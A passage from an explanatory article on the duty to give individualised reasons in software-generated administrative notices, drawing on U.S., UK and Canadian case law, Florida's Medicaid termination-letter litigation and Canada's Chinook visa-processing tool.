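# Templated automated notices and individualised reasons in administrative decisions

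## The duty to give reasons, and what a templated notice is

A templated notice is an official letter that software assembles from standard text and case data. Welfare offices, tax authorities, immigration departments and grant-making bodies send such letters to refuse an application, stop a payment or demand money back. An official (the officer) may read each letter carefully, approve it in seconds, or never see it. In many legal systems, the person who gets the letter (the recipient) has some right to know why the agency decided as it did. This duty to give reasons is an old subject in administrative law, the law that governs how public agencies make decisions. Templated notices raise the new question of how the duty applies when software can print a reason that nobody has worked out.

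An invented example shows what is at stake. A retired woman applies to her local authority for a heating grant and receives this:

> We have refused your application for a heating grant. Your household does not meet the income requirements of the scheme.

Suppose the authority had sent this instead:

> We have refused your application for a heating grant. The income limit for a household of two is £1,900 a month. We counted £2,140: your pension of £1,390 and a payment of £750 from M. Keller on your March bank statement. Rule 6 requires us to count regular payments from other people.

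After the first letter, she can ring a helpline, post every document she owns or, most likely, assume that the authority knows its own rules. The second letter gives her details she can challenge. M. Keller is her brother, who was repaying a loan. He paid once, so the payment was not regular and rule 6 does not apply to it. Without that payment, her income is £1,390, well within the limit.

The first letter is boilerplate, meaning standard wording used in many decisions. The second gives individualised reasons, stating the facts of this case and connecting them to the rule and the result. Either could be a templated notice, since a program that holds the pension figure and the bank entry can print the second letter as easily as the first. Whether a templated notice gives individualised reasons depends on which blanks the template has and whether the facts that fill them decided the case.

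### What reasons are for

The most obvious use of reasons is to help the recipient challenge the decision. The classic authority is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City residents sued because officials had stopped their welfare payments, or were about to, without a prior hearing. The Court held that the Constitution's guarantee of due process entitled them to a hearing before the payments stopped, and to "timely and adequate notice detailing the reasons". It linked these rights to the residents' claims that officials had relied on wrong or misleading facts or misapplied rules to particular cases. The heating authority misapplied a rule, and only the longer letter lets the recipient see that.

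A real letter from 1972 shows the same thing. Eldridge, a worker, was receiving federal disability benefits for chronic anxiety and back strain, and doctors had later diagnosed diabetes. The state agency wrote that his diabetes was under control, that his back no longer severely restricted him and that his emotional problems no longer ruled out all work. Eldridge replied that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back. He did not persuade the agency and later lost in the U.S. Supreme Court (*Mathews v. Eldridge*, 1976), but his reply disputed a finding that a doctor could confirm or refute.

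Agencies argue that recipients know their own circumstances and can work out the reason for a decision themselves, but the House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, rejected that argument in *R v Secretary of State for the Home Department, ex p. Doody* (1993). The Home Secretary, the interior minister, had fixed the minimum periods that four men serving life sentences for murder would serve as punishment, ranging from 11 to 20 years, and had refused to explain the figures. The government argued that a prisoner who had sat through his own trial could deduce the reasons. Lord Mustill, with whom the other four judges agreed, replied that the prisoner knew what materials the court had seen but not what the judge and the minister "made of them", nor whether the minister had looked at anything else. The same reasoning applies to benefits and taxes. The woman in the example knew that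 her brother had sent her £750, but not that the authority had counted it.

Reasons also let a supervisor, an appeal tribunal or a court check the decision. In judicial review, a court examines whether an agency's decision was lawful, which is hard to do when the agency gives only the result. *Doody* rested partly on this ground, because a prisoner who knows only the facts of the crime and the number of years can hardly discover whether the decision went wrong. The English Court of Appeal had reasoned the same way two years earlier in *Cunningham*, which Oxford University Press' notes on *Reasons* summarise. A board had, without explanation, awarded a prison officer less than half the compensation that an employment tribunal would have given, and the judges required reasons so that a court could tell whether the award was lawful.

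American law goes further and holds an agency to the reasons it relied on when it acted. The rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943). Managers of a utility holding company had bought its preferred shares while the Commission, the federal regulator of securities markets, was considering their plans to reorganise the company. The Commission found no fraud, but it refused to let those shares convert into new stock as everyone else's would, because it held that principles laid down by courts forbade managers to trade in this way. The Supreme Court found that they did not. The Commission's lawyers then offered a better argument, drawn from its long experience of how managers can time and steer a reorganisation, but the Court declined to uphold the order on a ground the Commission had not relied on when it acted. Kevin Stack, in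 *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, points out that this is unusual, because American courts regularly uphold statutes on grounds that Congress never stated, and appeal courts can affirm a lower court that reached the right result for the wrong reason.

If an agency sends a templated notice and the ground on which it acted was wrong, its lawyers cannot defend the decision by offering a valid ground afterwards. But courts applying the test consider the whole record, not only the letter, so an officer's notes on the file may supply reasons missing from the notice.

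Justice Black, dissenting with two colleagues, thought it pointless to send the case back for better reasons. The Court could make the Commission "use more words", he wrote, but these would not make its purpose any clearer, and demands for detailed findings could bog agencies down in minutiae. Events partly bore him out. The Commission reconsidered and ruled against the managers again, and in *SEC v. Chenery Corp* (1947) the Supreme Court let that ruling stand. The managers had gained a four-year delay and an explanation. But the Commission already had a policy and had merely defended it badly, whereas an agency that has misread a bank statement may have to change its decision once it writes down the correct facts.

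The last use of reasons is to prompt the officer to check the evidence. An officer who must write that £750 from M. Keller was a regular payment has to look at the statement, and may notice that the payment appears only once. *Goldberg* comes close to this idea when it requires the person who decides after a hearing to state the reasons and indicate the evidence, to show that the decision rests on the evidence and the law. None of these judgments offers evidence on whether writing reasons actually improves the officer's thinking, which is a question of psychology.

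Software does the most damage here. In many systems the officer or the program selects a reason code, which prints a fixed sentence as the reason for the decision. The sentence is fluent and correct in tone whether the officer spent an hour on the file or approved forty cases in a row. A court can tell from it which code was selected, but cannot infer that anyone compared the bank statement with rule 6. Better templates only partly solve this. A notice that includes the £750 and the name M. Keller gives the recipient a fair chance to object and gives a tribunal something to check, but it can also go out without an officer having opened the file.

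### How much explanation the law demands

No court in these cases required full reasons for every decision. Lord Mustill accepted in *Doody* that English law recognised no general duty to give reasons for administrative decisions. Fairness could imply one in the circumstances, but even then the prisoners had a right only to the gist of what the judges had advised the minister. Oxford University Press' *Chapter 6 Notes on key cases* explains that Sedley J later sorted the English cases into two groups. Some decisions routinely require reasons because of their nature and their impact on the person, while others require them only if something about the particular decision triggers the duty, such as a result so odd that it needs explaining.

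In the United States the working test comes from *Mathews*, and it puts the cost of procedure openly on the scales. A court weighs three things:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk that the existing procedure will produce a mistake, and how far an extra safeguard would probably reduce it
- the government's interest, including the money and staff time that the safeguard would take

Under that test, Eldridge had no right to a hearing before his benefits stopped. Disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need, and the decision to stop them relied mostly on medical reports. The Court added that money spent protecting people who will probably be found ineligible "may in the end come out of the pockets of the deserving".

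Justice Brennan was the first to criticise that reasoning, noting in dissent that Eldridge's family had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession. The parties also disagreed about how often the agency erred. The reversal rate was 58.6 per cent for reconsidered decisions that went to appeal, but 3.3 per cent overall. The majority gave both figures limited weight, partly because recipients could submit new evidence at any stage, so a reversal did not prove that the first decision had been wrong on the evidence then available.

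*Mathews* cut back the right to a hearing, but the procedure the Court approved still required individualised reasons. Before benefits stopped, the agency sent the recipient a letter with its tentative reasons and a summary of the evidence behind them, gave the recipient's representative access to the file, and allowed a reply. An agency that relies on *Mathews* to avoid hearings but sends boilerplate omits a safeguard that helped justify postponing the hearing.

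Canadian law emphasises justification. In the leading case, *Canada (Minister of Citizenship and Immigration) v. Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against the government in a dispute over the citizenship of a man born in Toronto to Russian spies. Canadian courts normally ask whether a decision was reasonable, and accept it if it was, even where they would have decided differently. According to Canada Regulatory Review's *Supreme Court of Canada redefines approach to review of administrative decisions*, courts judge reasonableness by whether the decision as a whole is "transparent, intelligible and justified", including to the people subject to it. The Court's plain-language summary, *Case in Brief*, says that some decisions need no reasons, but that people need to understand the decisions that apply to them.

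Daly, in *Vavilov and the Culture of Justification in Administrative Law*, cites a federal judge's observation that courts used to look at the result before the reasons, but since *Vavilov* must read the reasons first and ask whether they support the result. The reasons should also show that the decision-maker listened to what the person argued, which Administrative Law Matters' *The Meaning of Reasonableness Review after Vavilov* calls responsive justification. Stock sentences do this poorly because they were written before the recipient had argued anything. The law firm Torys, in *Don't Just Do It—justify It!* (2025), reported that the Supreme Court had again confirmed that justification is central.

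### Rules and judgement

Lord Mustill opened his speech in *Doody* with a contrast that clears up much of the confusion about templates. When a jury convicts someone of murder, he said, the judge's task in passing sentence is "entirely mechanical", because the law prescribes life imprisonment whatever the judge thinks of the crime. The Home Secretary's later choice of 12 years or 15 called for a judgement about the gravity of the crime, and the Home Secretary's view often differed from the judges'. A prisoner who knew the verdict therefore knew the reason for the life sentence, but not the reason for the number of years.

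Many agency decisions, like the judge's, apply a fixed rule to a few facts, such as that a form arrived after the deadline or that income exceeded the limit. Individualised reasons for such a decision can be short. They need to state the rule, the facts the agency used, where it got them, and any arithmetic. Software can print all of that at almost no cost, since the program needed the same data to reach the result. The government then has almost no burden to weigh under *Mathews*, and it is hard to justify the bare sentence about "income requirements".

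Other decisions depend on judgement, such as whether an applicant for a Canadian visa will leave when the visa expires, or whether an illness rules out all work. Here a list of facts followed by a conclusion is not enough, because the recipient, like the prisoners in *Doody*, needs to know what the officer made of the facts. Adequate reasons name the considerations that mattered and explain why the opposing evidence did not prevail. No fill-in blank does this well, because it would have to hold the whole argument. Software also lowers the cost less here, since most of it is the officer's time.

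Many schemes mix the two, and people disagree about which they are looking at. In *Mathews* the majority called the disability decision "more sharply focused and easily documented" than a welfare decision, while the trial court had thought that it could involve subjective judgement on conflicting evidence. The invented rule 6 raises the same problem, because somebody has to decide what makes a payment "regular". If a programmer decides that any transfer above £500 counts, a judgement has become an unannounced rule. Agencies may make rules, and the Court remarked in *Chenery* that the case would have looked very different had the Commission issued a general rule and then applied it. But people can read and challenge a published rule, while hardly anyone outside the agency sees a threshold in a program.

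### What software changed

Form letters are older than computers, and mass administration is not new either. Justice Black's dissent in *Goldberg* counted more than a million people on the relief rolls in New York State alone. A useful comparison is the procedure that New York City adopted in 1968, while that case was under way. A caseworker with doubts about someone's eligibility first had to discuss them with that person. If the doubts remained, the caseworker recommended termination to a supervisor. A supervisor who agreed then sent a letter with the reasons and seven days' notice. The Supreme Court faulted the city for denying recipients a hearing in person but found nothing wrong with the notice. It thought that a letter combined with a conversation was probably the most effective way to reach people.

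Under that procedure, every termination required a conversation and a supervisor's attention, which limited how many the city could issue in a week. A program that compares benefit records with payroll data can prepare thousands of notices overnight. Officers are also further removed from the text of the notices. New York's supervisor sent the letter and could presumably answer a question about it, whereas an officer today may see a code on a screen and never the paragraph it inserts in the notice.

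Control over the wording has changed the most. A clerk could once cross out a line that did not fit and type a better one. Modern notice systems store the sentences in a library that officers often cannot edit, so a change may require a request to a technical team or an outside contractor. A bad sentence then goes to everyone whose case has its code, which is the sort of complaint behind the lawsuit over Florida's Medicaid notices. An agency could also fix every future letter by correcting the sentence once, provided that someone with access to the library learns that it is wrong.

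## How software builds a notice from codes and standard paragraphs

Medicaid pays for the health care of Americans on low incomes. The states run it, largely with federal money, and in Florida the Department of Children and Families decides who qualifies. The department prints about 100,000 notices a day for all its benefit programmes. Its process for making them is unusually well documented because recipients sued in 2023 over the letters that ended their coverage. Judge Marcia Morales Howard of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida heard testimony from the department's managers, its call-centre director and the contractor who maintains its software. Her *Findings of Fact & Conclusions of Law* (2026) describes the process down to individual screens. The case, *Chianne D. v. Harris*, concerns family-related Medicaid, which covers children, pregnant women, and parents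 and other caretakers.

### From income data to a closed case

The department reviews every recipient at least once a year, and more often if the family also applies for food or cash assistance. A caseworker, the officer in this system, collects the family's income from the application and from outside databases. One database, SWICA, holds gross pay, but the rules exclude pre-tax deductions such as health insurance premiums from income, so a caseworker who copies the SWICA figure may overstate the family's income. Until December 2023 the application form had no question about these deductions. A caseworker can also mistype a wage, rely on an old one, or enter a fortnightly wage as weekly, which makes the monthly figure about twice what it should be. The department does not tell the family which figures it has chosen.

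The figures go into FLORIDA, a mainframe system that dates from 1991. The program first works out who belongs to the household, which is not the same as counting the people at the address. Membership depends largely on who claims whom for tax, so a person under the same roof may not count and a relative living elsewhere may. The program then compares the household's income with a limit that varies with the size of the household and with the recipient's category, such as child, pregnant woman or parent. Written as a rule:

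> A person qualifies if countable income ≤ the limit for that category and household size.

The department's policy manual makes this look harder than it is. It starts from a base limit and takes up to two allowances off the income before comparing them. But taking an allowance off the income has the same effect as adding it to the limit:

> income − allowance 1 − allowance 2 ≤ base limit
>
> is the same test as
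>
> income ≤ base limit + allowance 1 + allowance 2

A single figure is therefore enough to state the limit for each combination of category and household size. William Roberts, who works on Medicaid policy for the department, calculated it this way at trial. When the judge asked why the department could not state the limit as one number, he could not give a reason.

A screen called "Budget" briefly shows all the values in the rule together. If the person fails on income, the caseworker presses Enter and the software tests for a second programme, Medically Needy, which pays nothing in any month until the family has run up a set amount of medical bills. When the software builds the second result, it deletes the Medicaid Budget screen. The new screen still shows the household size and total income, but it omits the Medicaid limit and reuses the label "countable net income" for a number that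 leaves out the allowances. The raw data stay in the system, but anyone who later wants to know why the family failed has to redo the calculation.

The deletion also removes the reason code, because the program attaches code 241, for excessive income, to the failed result. The caseworker, who has to close the old coverage by hand, was supposed to type the code in again. LaQuetta Anderson, who had worked at the department for 38 years and was its link between the policy and computer staff, testified that the system filled in code 241 whenever someone was over the limit. The system did not always do so, and some people who lost coverage because of their income received letters without the code.

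### Choosing the reason

The department had about 576 reason codes for Medicaid, 86 of them for telling people they were ineligible. Caseworkers cannot edit the sentences that these codes print, and a section of the letter has room for three of them. New caseworkers learned little more than where to find the list. The department expected each of them to handle 400 to 600 cases a month. At 600 cases, a month of 21 eight-hour days leaves about 17 minutes for each.

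Code 241 was the only one specific to income, but the department let caseworkers use several others for the same decision. Until it reworded four of them in December 2023, they printed the following:

| Code | Sentence in the letter | What a recipient could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 241 | "Your household income is too high to qualify for this program" | Some income figure is above some limit |
| 227 | You or a household member "remain eligible for Medicaid under a different Medicaid coverage group" | Coverage continues |
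| 249 | "You are receiving the same type of assistance from another program" | Something equivalent has replaced Medicaid |
| 290 | "Eligibility requirements not met" | Any requirement at all may be the problem |
| 374 | "No household members are eligible for this program" | The whole family has failed, for an unknown reason |

The sentences for codes 227 and 249 are misleading at best for someone moved from full Medicaid to Medically Needy, because the two programmes are not comparable, as the department's witnesses agreed. Roberts and another long-serving employee testified that code 227 should not convey an income decision. Tonyaleah Veltkamp, a senior manager over the eligibility staff, testified that it could, though the department preferred something more specific. Veltkamp explained that caseworkers had used it for years and that "sometimes your fingers do the talking". A June 2023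 memo on error-prone codes told staff not to use 249 for moves to Medically Needy. Veltkamp said that policy allowed it anyway, and knew of no later check on whether the memo had changed anything.

The rewording helped less than it could have. Codes 290 and 374 now add that the person does not qualify "due to income and/or a change in your household circumstances". Asked how a recipient could tell which reason applied, Veltkamp answered, "They wouldn't be able to know." In August 2024, after the trial, the department changed the software so that it would no longer delete code 241. That should put the word "income" in more letters, but it does not add the missing figures, and caseworkers could still include one of the misleading codes alongside code 241.

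### Joining the pieces

Closing the case triggers the letter. Overnight, the system finds every action that caseworkers took that day, gathers the data needed for each one, and merges everything for the same payee into a single file. Formatting software then inserts the file's data into templates. The English templates number about 50, and their original versions all date from 2009. A fact can appear only if the template has a placeholder for it, and these had placeholders for names, dates, codes and legal citations, but none for the household's income or size.

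Merging was meant to spare families many separate letters, but Judge Howard thought the evidence showed "the fallacy of that logic". The program tests each person in every category, and several of those tests can each produce a section, nearly always headed "Medicaid" with no mention of the category. A section may also list relatives whose coverage is not in question. Chianne D., a mother in Jacksonville, received 11 pages with eight health-benefit sections. One listed her newborn son as ineligible, and another, several pages later, listed him as eligible. None of the department's witnesses could give a general rule for how the program grouped the names.

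The legal citation comes from another table, which pairs each code with a provision. For code 241, the table listed rule 65A-4.220 of the Florida Administrative Code, which governs temporary cash assistance and does not cover Medicaid income limits. A recipient who looked up that rule could be worse off than one who ignored the citation. If a cell in the table was blank, the letter had no citation, and if it contained Xs, the letter printed them.

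Every letter ended with the same footer, which for a time was also wrong. It warned recipients that they would have to repay benefits if they asked for a hearing and lost, which was not the department's policy for Medicaid. Kimber Taylor, a plaintiff with a newborn son, decided against a hearing partly out of that fear. The department changed "will" to "may" in October 2023, after the lawsuit began. In April 2024 it corrected the passage and explained how to ask for a faster appeal. Requests for urgent hearings then rose from one or two a month to as many as ten a week, which suggests that changing one standard paragraph can affect what many recipients do.

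The software then posts the letter, or emails the recipient that it is online, without a caseworker reading it first. The department used to review a sample of cases each month, but the reviewers checked whether the decision was right and whether the letter was in the recipient's language, and never looked at the code.

Caseworkers in Ontario Works, the social assistance programme of the Canadian province of Ontario, also depend on case-management software. The legal scholar Jennifer Raso has studied the programme's decision letters and questions the legal habit of reading reasons as one official's account of a decision. Her criticism fits Florida well, because there a caseworker picks the code, someone else wrote the sentence years earlier, a table supplies the law and a program arranges the names.

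### Testing the letter against the rule

The rule uses four values: countable income, household size, category and limit. A simple test of a notice is whether the recipient can find in it each value the decision used. Florida's letters did not state the income, household size or limit, and they rarely stated the category.

Code 241 is in effect the inequality without its numbers. A mother who receives it may know her own wages to the dollar and still not know which mistake, if any, the department made. It may have used someone else's wages, or last year's. It may have missed one of her children, which lowers the limit, or tested her as a parent when she should still count as a new mother. Each mistake calls for different evidence, such as payslips, a tax return or a child's date of birth. Judge Barbara Lagoa, who later wrote the appeal court's opinion, said the recipient "does not know what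 objection to make", as quoted in The Florida Trib's *Appeals court upholds ruling that Florida's Medicaid termination notices were unconstitutional*.

The plaintiffs' cases show that no single figure would be enough. Taylor was on unpaid leave and had reported no income, but the department relied on old data from an outside source. Judge Howard found that Taylor could easily have spotted this had the letter included the income figure. In Chianne D.'s case, only the category would have exposed the mistake, not the income figure. In Florida, a woman who qualifies for Medicaid while pregnant keeps it for 12 months after the pregnancy, whatever she earns, but the department cut Chianne D. off after four.

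### The case of A.V.

A.V. was two years old when the department ended her Medicaid. According to The Florida Trib, it had counted six people in her household instead of eight, which lowered the monthly limit from $6,110 to $4,868. It had also credited the family with $6,456.99 a month, although the family had reported $4,727.10. Setting both errors side by side gives four possible results:

| | Income the department used: $6,456.99 | Income the family reported: $4,727.10 |
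|---|---|---|
| **Household of 6, limit $4,868** | Over by $1,588.99 (the decision) | Under by $140.90 |
| **Household of 8, limit $6,110** | Over by $346.99 | Under by $1,382.90 (correct) |

Only the income error changed the result. With the correct income, A.V. would have narrowly qualified even if the department had still counted six people in her household. If her mother, Jennifer V., had learned only that the department had left out two people and had corrected that, A.V. still would not have qualified.

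She learned neither. *Response Brief for Plaintiffs-Appellees* (Grusin, DeBriere and colleagues, 2026), which the plaintiffs' lawyers wrote with page references to the ruling, describes a letter with seven Medically Needy sections and one Medicaid section. The Medicaid section listed seven names and gave as its reason the sentence for code 227, about remaining eligible in a different coverage group. Even the number of names was misleading, since the program had counted six people and the household had eight. Jennifer V. first thought that the department was adjusting the family's share of medical costs, and then that it was moving A.V. to another insurance programme. She rang two or three times, waited at least 45 minutes, and never reached a person. A.V. went without coverage for months, while her mother paid for care by credit card and skipped a screening and a vaccination. At trial Roberts,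 despite his knowledge of the rules, could not work out the decision from the letter, the family's online account or the department's website.

Here is how the letter might have read, with the missing details in brackets:

> A.V.'s Medicaid coverage will end on (date) because, on our figures, your household's income is above the limit. A.V.'s category is child aged 2. We counted 6 people in your household (their names) and a monthly income of $6,456.99, from (source and date). You reported $4,727.10. The monthly limit for this category is $4,868 for 6 people and $6,110 for 8. If we have left someone out, or our income figure is wrong or out of date, you have until (date) to tell us. You can also ask for a hearing.

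Jennifer V. could check this notice at home. She would see from the names which two people were missing, and from the two income figures that the department had set aside the income she reported. An ordinary template would give the income limit only for six people. This notice also gives the limit for eight so that she can see what adding the two missing people would change, though a link to a table of limits would do nearly as well.

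### Help by telephone

Florida's answer to the missing figures was that recipients could ask for them. Judge Howard accepted that the letter need not contain everything, provided that some other source reliably gave recipients the rest. So she looked closely at the department's call centre, which took almost two million calls in April 2024, the last month in evidence. The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida traced what happened to them:

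- About 594,000 calls ended in the automated menu. For someone who had lost Medicaid, the menu could read out the same sentence as the letter.
- About 1.38 million callers asked for a person. The system disconnected 744,000 of those calls, or 53.9 per cent, because the queues were full.
- Nearly a third of the calls that did enter a queue ended before anyone answered. The average wait was 20 minutes and 33 seconds.
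- Agents answered 444,319 calls, about 32 per cent of the requests.

Callers who reached an agent could still get a wrong answer. Questions about a termination had to go to the most highly trained agents, about 313 for the whole state, and the department expected calls to average six or seven minutes, including note-writing. Because FLORIDA had deleted the Medicaid calculation, the agent had to find the limit again by hand in a table, without a script. Even the call-centre director thought the limit would be on the screen. In one recorded call with a pregnant woman named Lily Mezquita, the agent, while consulting a support line, miscalculated the limit in two different ways and insisted that protection during pregnancy had lapsed with the pandemic rules.

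Florida objected that these figures count calls, not people. The objection is fair, because someone who gets through on the fifth attempt adds four failures and one success, so more than 32 per cent of callers may eventually have reached an agent. But the department measured its own performance by calls and gave no figures per caller.

Chianne D. herself was a better example. Bardos, Moore and Lukis (2026) note in *Appellants' Opening Brief*, written for the state, that agents told her on four calls that she and her daughter would lose coverage because of income, and gave her the exact amount used. But several agents and a supervisor missed that she should still have had postpartum coverage, so nobody told her. She later withdrew her request for a hearing without finding the error.

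### Florida's other arguments

Florida's main legal argument was that the Constitution requires very little of a notice. At the appeal hearing, its lawyer, Andy Bardos, said a notice had to give the action, its date and a reason. Judge Adalberto Jordan asked whether it needed nothing else, and Bardos replied that this was the minimum, according to Florida Phoenix's *Federal appeals court finds Florida's Medicaid termination letters insufficient*.

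Florida's position had some support in precedent. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeal court that covers Florida, had approved standard-form notices in a 1989 case about benefits for black lung disease and in *Arrington v. Helms* (2006), about child support. But the notices in *Arrington* contained the amounts the state had collected and paid out, so a parent could compare them with the court order and the cheque, while Florida's letters gave recipients nothing to compare. Florida also relied on New York's short letters in *Goldberg*, but Grusin and colleagues point out that those followed a compulsory conversation with a caseworker, which Florida did not have.

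According to the Florida Health Justice Project's *FHJP Court Victory* (2026), the state also argued that the law presumes everyone knows the published rules, so a notice need not explain them. Even if that is right about the rules, it cannot apply to the facts, because nobody can learn from a statute that the department has left two people out of their household. The rules were also hard to use. The table of limits did not show that the amounts were monthly, and its "Family Size" column really meant the tax-based household. Neither the table nor the chapter on how to do the calculation referred to the other. Judge Howard wrote that she understood the table only after hearing a great deal of testimony about it.

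The department was replacing its old system piece by piece over six years, at an estimated cost of $183 million. It had left the eligibility notices to the final year, which on the timetable at trial would begin in 2027. The two sides disagreed over estimates of 12,000 and 28,072 hours of work to change the notices sooner. Altering a mainframe on which millions of people's benefits depend is risky, and an official might reasonably prefer to do it once.

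Still, there was strong evidence that the department could print the missing data. The household size and total income remain on the Medically Needy screen, and the raw data behind the deleted calculation are still stored. For food and cash assistance, the department's online accounts already displayed an income threshold specific to the case. The limit was the hardest value to retrieve, and Judge Howard relented on it. She allowed the department to link to a table of limits as long as the letter included the household size and category needed to read it.

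### The injunction and what followed

Judge Howard ruled on 6 January 2026 that the letters violated due process. She wrote that they "border on the incomprehensible" (quoted in Avery, DeBriere and colleagues, 2026, *Case Explainer*). Her ruling covers a class of nearly 500,000 people whom Florida had found ineligible because of their income since 31 March 2023, and whose letters left out the income or the limit used.

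She barred the department from ending any class member's Medicaid because of income until its letters made clear whose coverage was ending and why. Each letter must include the household size and the countable income. It must also identify the person's previous coverage category, explain any change, and let the recipient work out which categories the department tested and which limits it applied. The order requires less detail than the rewritten letter above, since the department need not name the people counted or list the income that the family reported.

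Florida appealed and asked for the order to be suspended during the appeal. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, in *Chianne D. v. Secretary for the Florida Agency for Health Care Administration* (2026), refused the suspension on 1 April. The state had until 1 May to send corrected notices to people without coverage or reinstate them, according to the Florida Health Justice Project's *Eleventh Circuit Update in Florida Medicaid Notice Case* (2026). By that date it had sent roughly a million corrected notices. Lynn Hearn, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, says that the regular notices now also contain the required information. Work that the department had scheduled for 2027 or later took less than four months under a court order. It may still have been expensive, but the old system evidently did not prevent it.

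Three judges unanimously rejected the appeal on 4 November 2026 (the date given in the National Health Law Program's *Chianne D. et al v. Jason Weida, Middle District of Florida*). According to The Florida Trib, Judge Lagoa's opinion responded to the complaint that the order forced Florida to show its calculations. She wrote that the order did not require agencies to reproduce every internal calculation or dictate the design of the letter. She also objected that the department gave its fullest explanation, a supervisor's review, only after the recipient had asked for a hearing, when it should have helped them decide whether to ask for one. After the ruling, it was unclear whether Florida would go to the Supreme Court.

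Hearn claims only that people can now see the figures in the new letters, not that the figures are always correct. Clearer letters may be producing more appeals, and the appeals office has a serious backlog, so some recipients are not getting the coverage they are entitled to while they wait. The department has begun sending letters to immigrants under new federal limits on Medicaid, and Hearn reports that some cite the wrong reason or an outdated rule. They also omit the immigration status the department has on file, which is the fact a recipient would most need to check.

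## When standard wording counts as a reason

Florida's letters failed because they left out the figures in a fixed rule. The case of Kimia Khosravi, an Iranian tour guide who applied to study hotel management in Canada, could not be settled by figures, because the officer had to judge whether the course made sense for her and whether she would go home afterwards. Canadian visa officers often explain refusals on these grounds in standard sentences, and the Federal Court, which reviews the refusals, has had to work out when a standard sentence is a sufficient reason.

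Justice Sébastien Grammond of the Federal Court gave the usual answer in *Safarian v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023). He wrote that boilerplate is "not in itself objectionable", but the court must be satisfied that the officer considered the facts of the case, and must be able to understand why the officer reached the conclusion. A court's acceptance or rejection of a sentence in one case therefore doesn't settle whether the same sentence is adequate in another.

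The judge has to compare a stock sentence with the file. In *Rezvani Gilkolaei* (2025) the Federal Court said that such a sentence may explain too little if it does not address significant contrary evidence. In *Shaikh* (2024) the Federal Court found that one of the officer's two grounds directly contradicted the evidence on the applicant's family ties.

Canadian courts presume that an officer considered all the evidence, including documents the officer never mentions, which puts applicants at a disadvantage. Without that presumption, officers would have to list and discuss every page. But in the Federal Court's *Mehrara v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2024), Justice Michael Battista pointed out that the presumption is not hard to overcome when the unmentioned evidence is central. Failing to mention one bank statement proves little, but if an officer never mentions the applicant's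 whole reason for coming, that is good evidence that the officer missed it.

### What Chinook does

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) keeps its files in the Global Case Management System (GCMS). Officers have to open many screens in it, and these load slowly in offices with poor internet connections. In March 2018 the department introduced Chinook, a tool built on Microsoft Excel. According to IRCC's *Processing aids*, it shows the information from an officer's assigned applications in a single window. The officer reviews each application and prepares a decision, with reasons if it is a refusal, and the tool copies these into GCMS. An immigration minister described Chinook to a parliamentary committee as a spreadsheet that saves officers from digging through "eight different windows", according to openparliament.ca.

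The judgment in *Mehrara* describes two of the tool's modules. Module 3 sorts applicants' details into columns such as age and marital status, and officers can open the application documents while they use it. Module 4 offers pre-generated reasons for refusal, which an officer can tailor to the applicant.

The department denies that any of this amounts to automated decision-making. A briefing for the same committee, IRCC's *CIMM* (2024), states that Chinook uses no artificial intelligence (AI), contains no decision-making algorithm and recommends nothing, and that using it does not make reviews less thorough. Officers themselves enter the "indicators" that warn colleagues of a trend or a concern, as well as keywords for urgent trips such as weddings. However, Chinook also displays notes from the department's other automated tools, some of which use advanced analytics.

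The Logic, a Canadian news outlet, reported the department's position that Chinook is not a decision-making tool, although it has a "decision-maker module". That position concerns who decides. Module 4 matters more for the quality of reasons, because picking a ready-made sentence that nearly fits takes less effort than writing one that fits exactly.

A sample study of overseas offices in December 2020 found officers 18 to 30 per cent more efficient. In its briefing, the department attributes the gain to less waiting for slow systems and a shorter review time for each application. Reading less of each file would also let officers get through more of them, and the department reports no matching figure for mistakes.

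### Two refusals that stood

Majid Haghshenas and Afzal Raja, both from Iran, applied for work permits as entrepreneurs. Each had to show that his business would bring Canada a significant benefit and that he would leave when the permit expired.

Haghshenas planned to install and repair lifts and escalators in British Columbia. The refusal letter said only that the officer was not satisfied he would leave Canada, "based on the purpose of your visit". The GCMS notes were far more specific. According to them, he planned to hire one mechanic and one engineer, and to pay the engineer less than the provincial average. He had forecast a first-year profit of more than $540,000 without evidence of any potential client. He had budgeted for an office but not for a warehouse to hold the equipment, and had not shown that the company had the licence it needed.

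In *Haghshenas v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), Justice Henry Brown of the Federal Court upheld the refusal. He agreed with the officer that the revenue forecast was speculative, since it simply assumed that the company would win an average share of the market. Haghshenas also argued that a decision made with Chinook could not be reasonable until the department explained how machine learning had replaced human input. Justice Brown replied that a visa officer had made the decision, and that a court should examine the decision itself, whether or not AI had helped to prepare it, because doing otherwise would "elevate process over substance".

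Raja, aged 67, had run his late father's Pakistani restaurant in Abadan for 30 years and wanted to open another in Georgina, Ontario, with seven employees. The officer noted that Georgina had about 45,000 people, that Raja had not secured premises, and that his sales estimates looked high for such a competitive trade. The officer also wrongly stated that the company's papers did not list him as a director.

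Justice Shirzad Ahmed upheld this refusal as well, in the Federal Court's *Raja v Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023). Raja's signed agreement with an agent to look for premises did not contradict the finding that he had none. The judge treated the mistake about the directors as minor, because the papers still did not show how much of the company Raja owned and the officer had other reasons. Raja had offered no evidence that Chinook affected his case.

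Both refusals contained boilerplate. The notes open with the same statement that the applicant's intended employment "does not appear reasonable given" what follows, and close with almost the same three lines. The refusals stood because, in between, each officer discussed facts that could only have come from that applicant's business plan.

The officer's notes on Haghshenas explain why the lift company might fail, but not why a weak business plan suggests that its owner would stay in Canada illegally. Only the standard closing sentence covered that step, which most needed an explanation. Haghshenas pointed out that his wife and children would remain in Iran, and that he had returned home from France, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. The notes mention neither point. Justice Brown declined to reweigh the evidence, relying on the presumption that the officer had considered it.

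### Three refusals that fell

Farshid Safarian, a 32-year-old industrial engineer, wanted to take an MBA in Canada. His employer had promised him a promotion when he graduated. The officer objected that his earlier studies were in another field, that he had held the same job for seven years, and that the employer's letter did not mention a higher salary. Justice Grammond called these reasons "devoid of logic". People often take an MBA after a degree in another field and some years of work, and a promised promotion is a benefit even if the letter doesn't mention pay.

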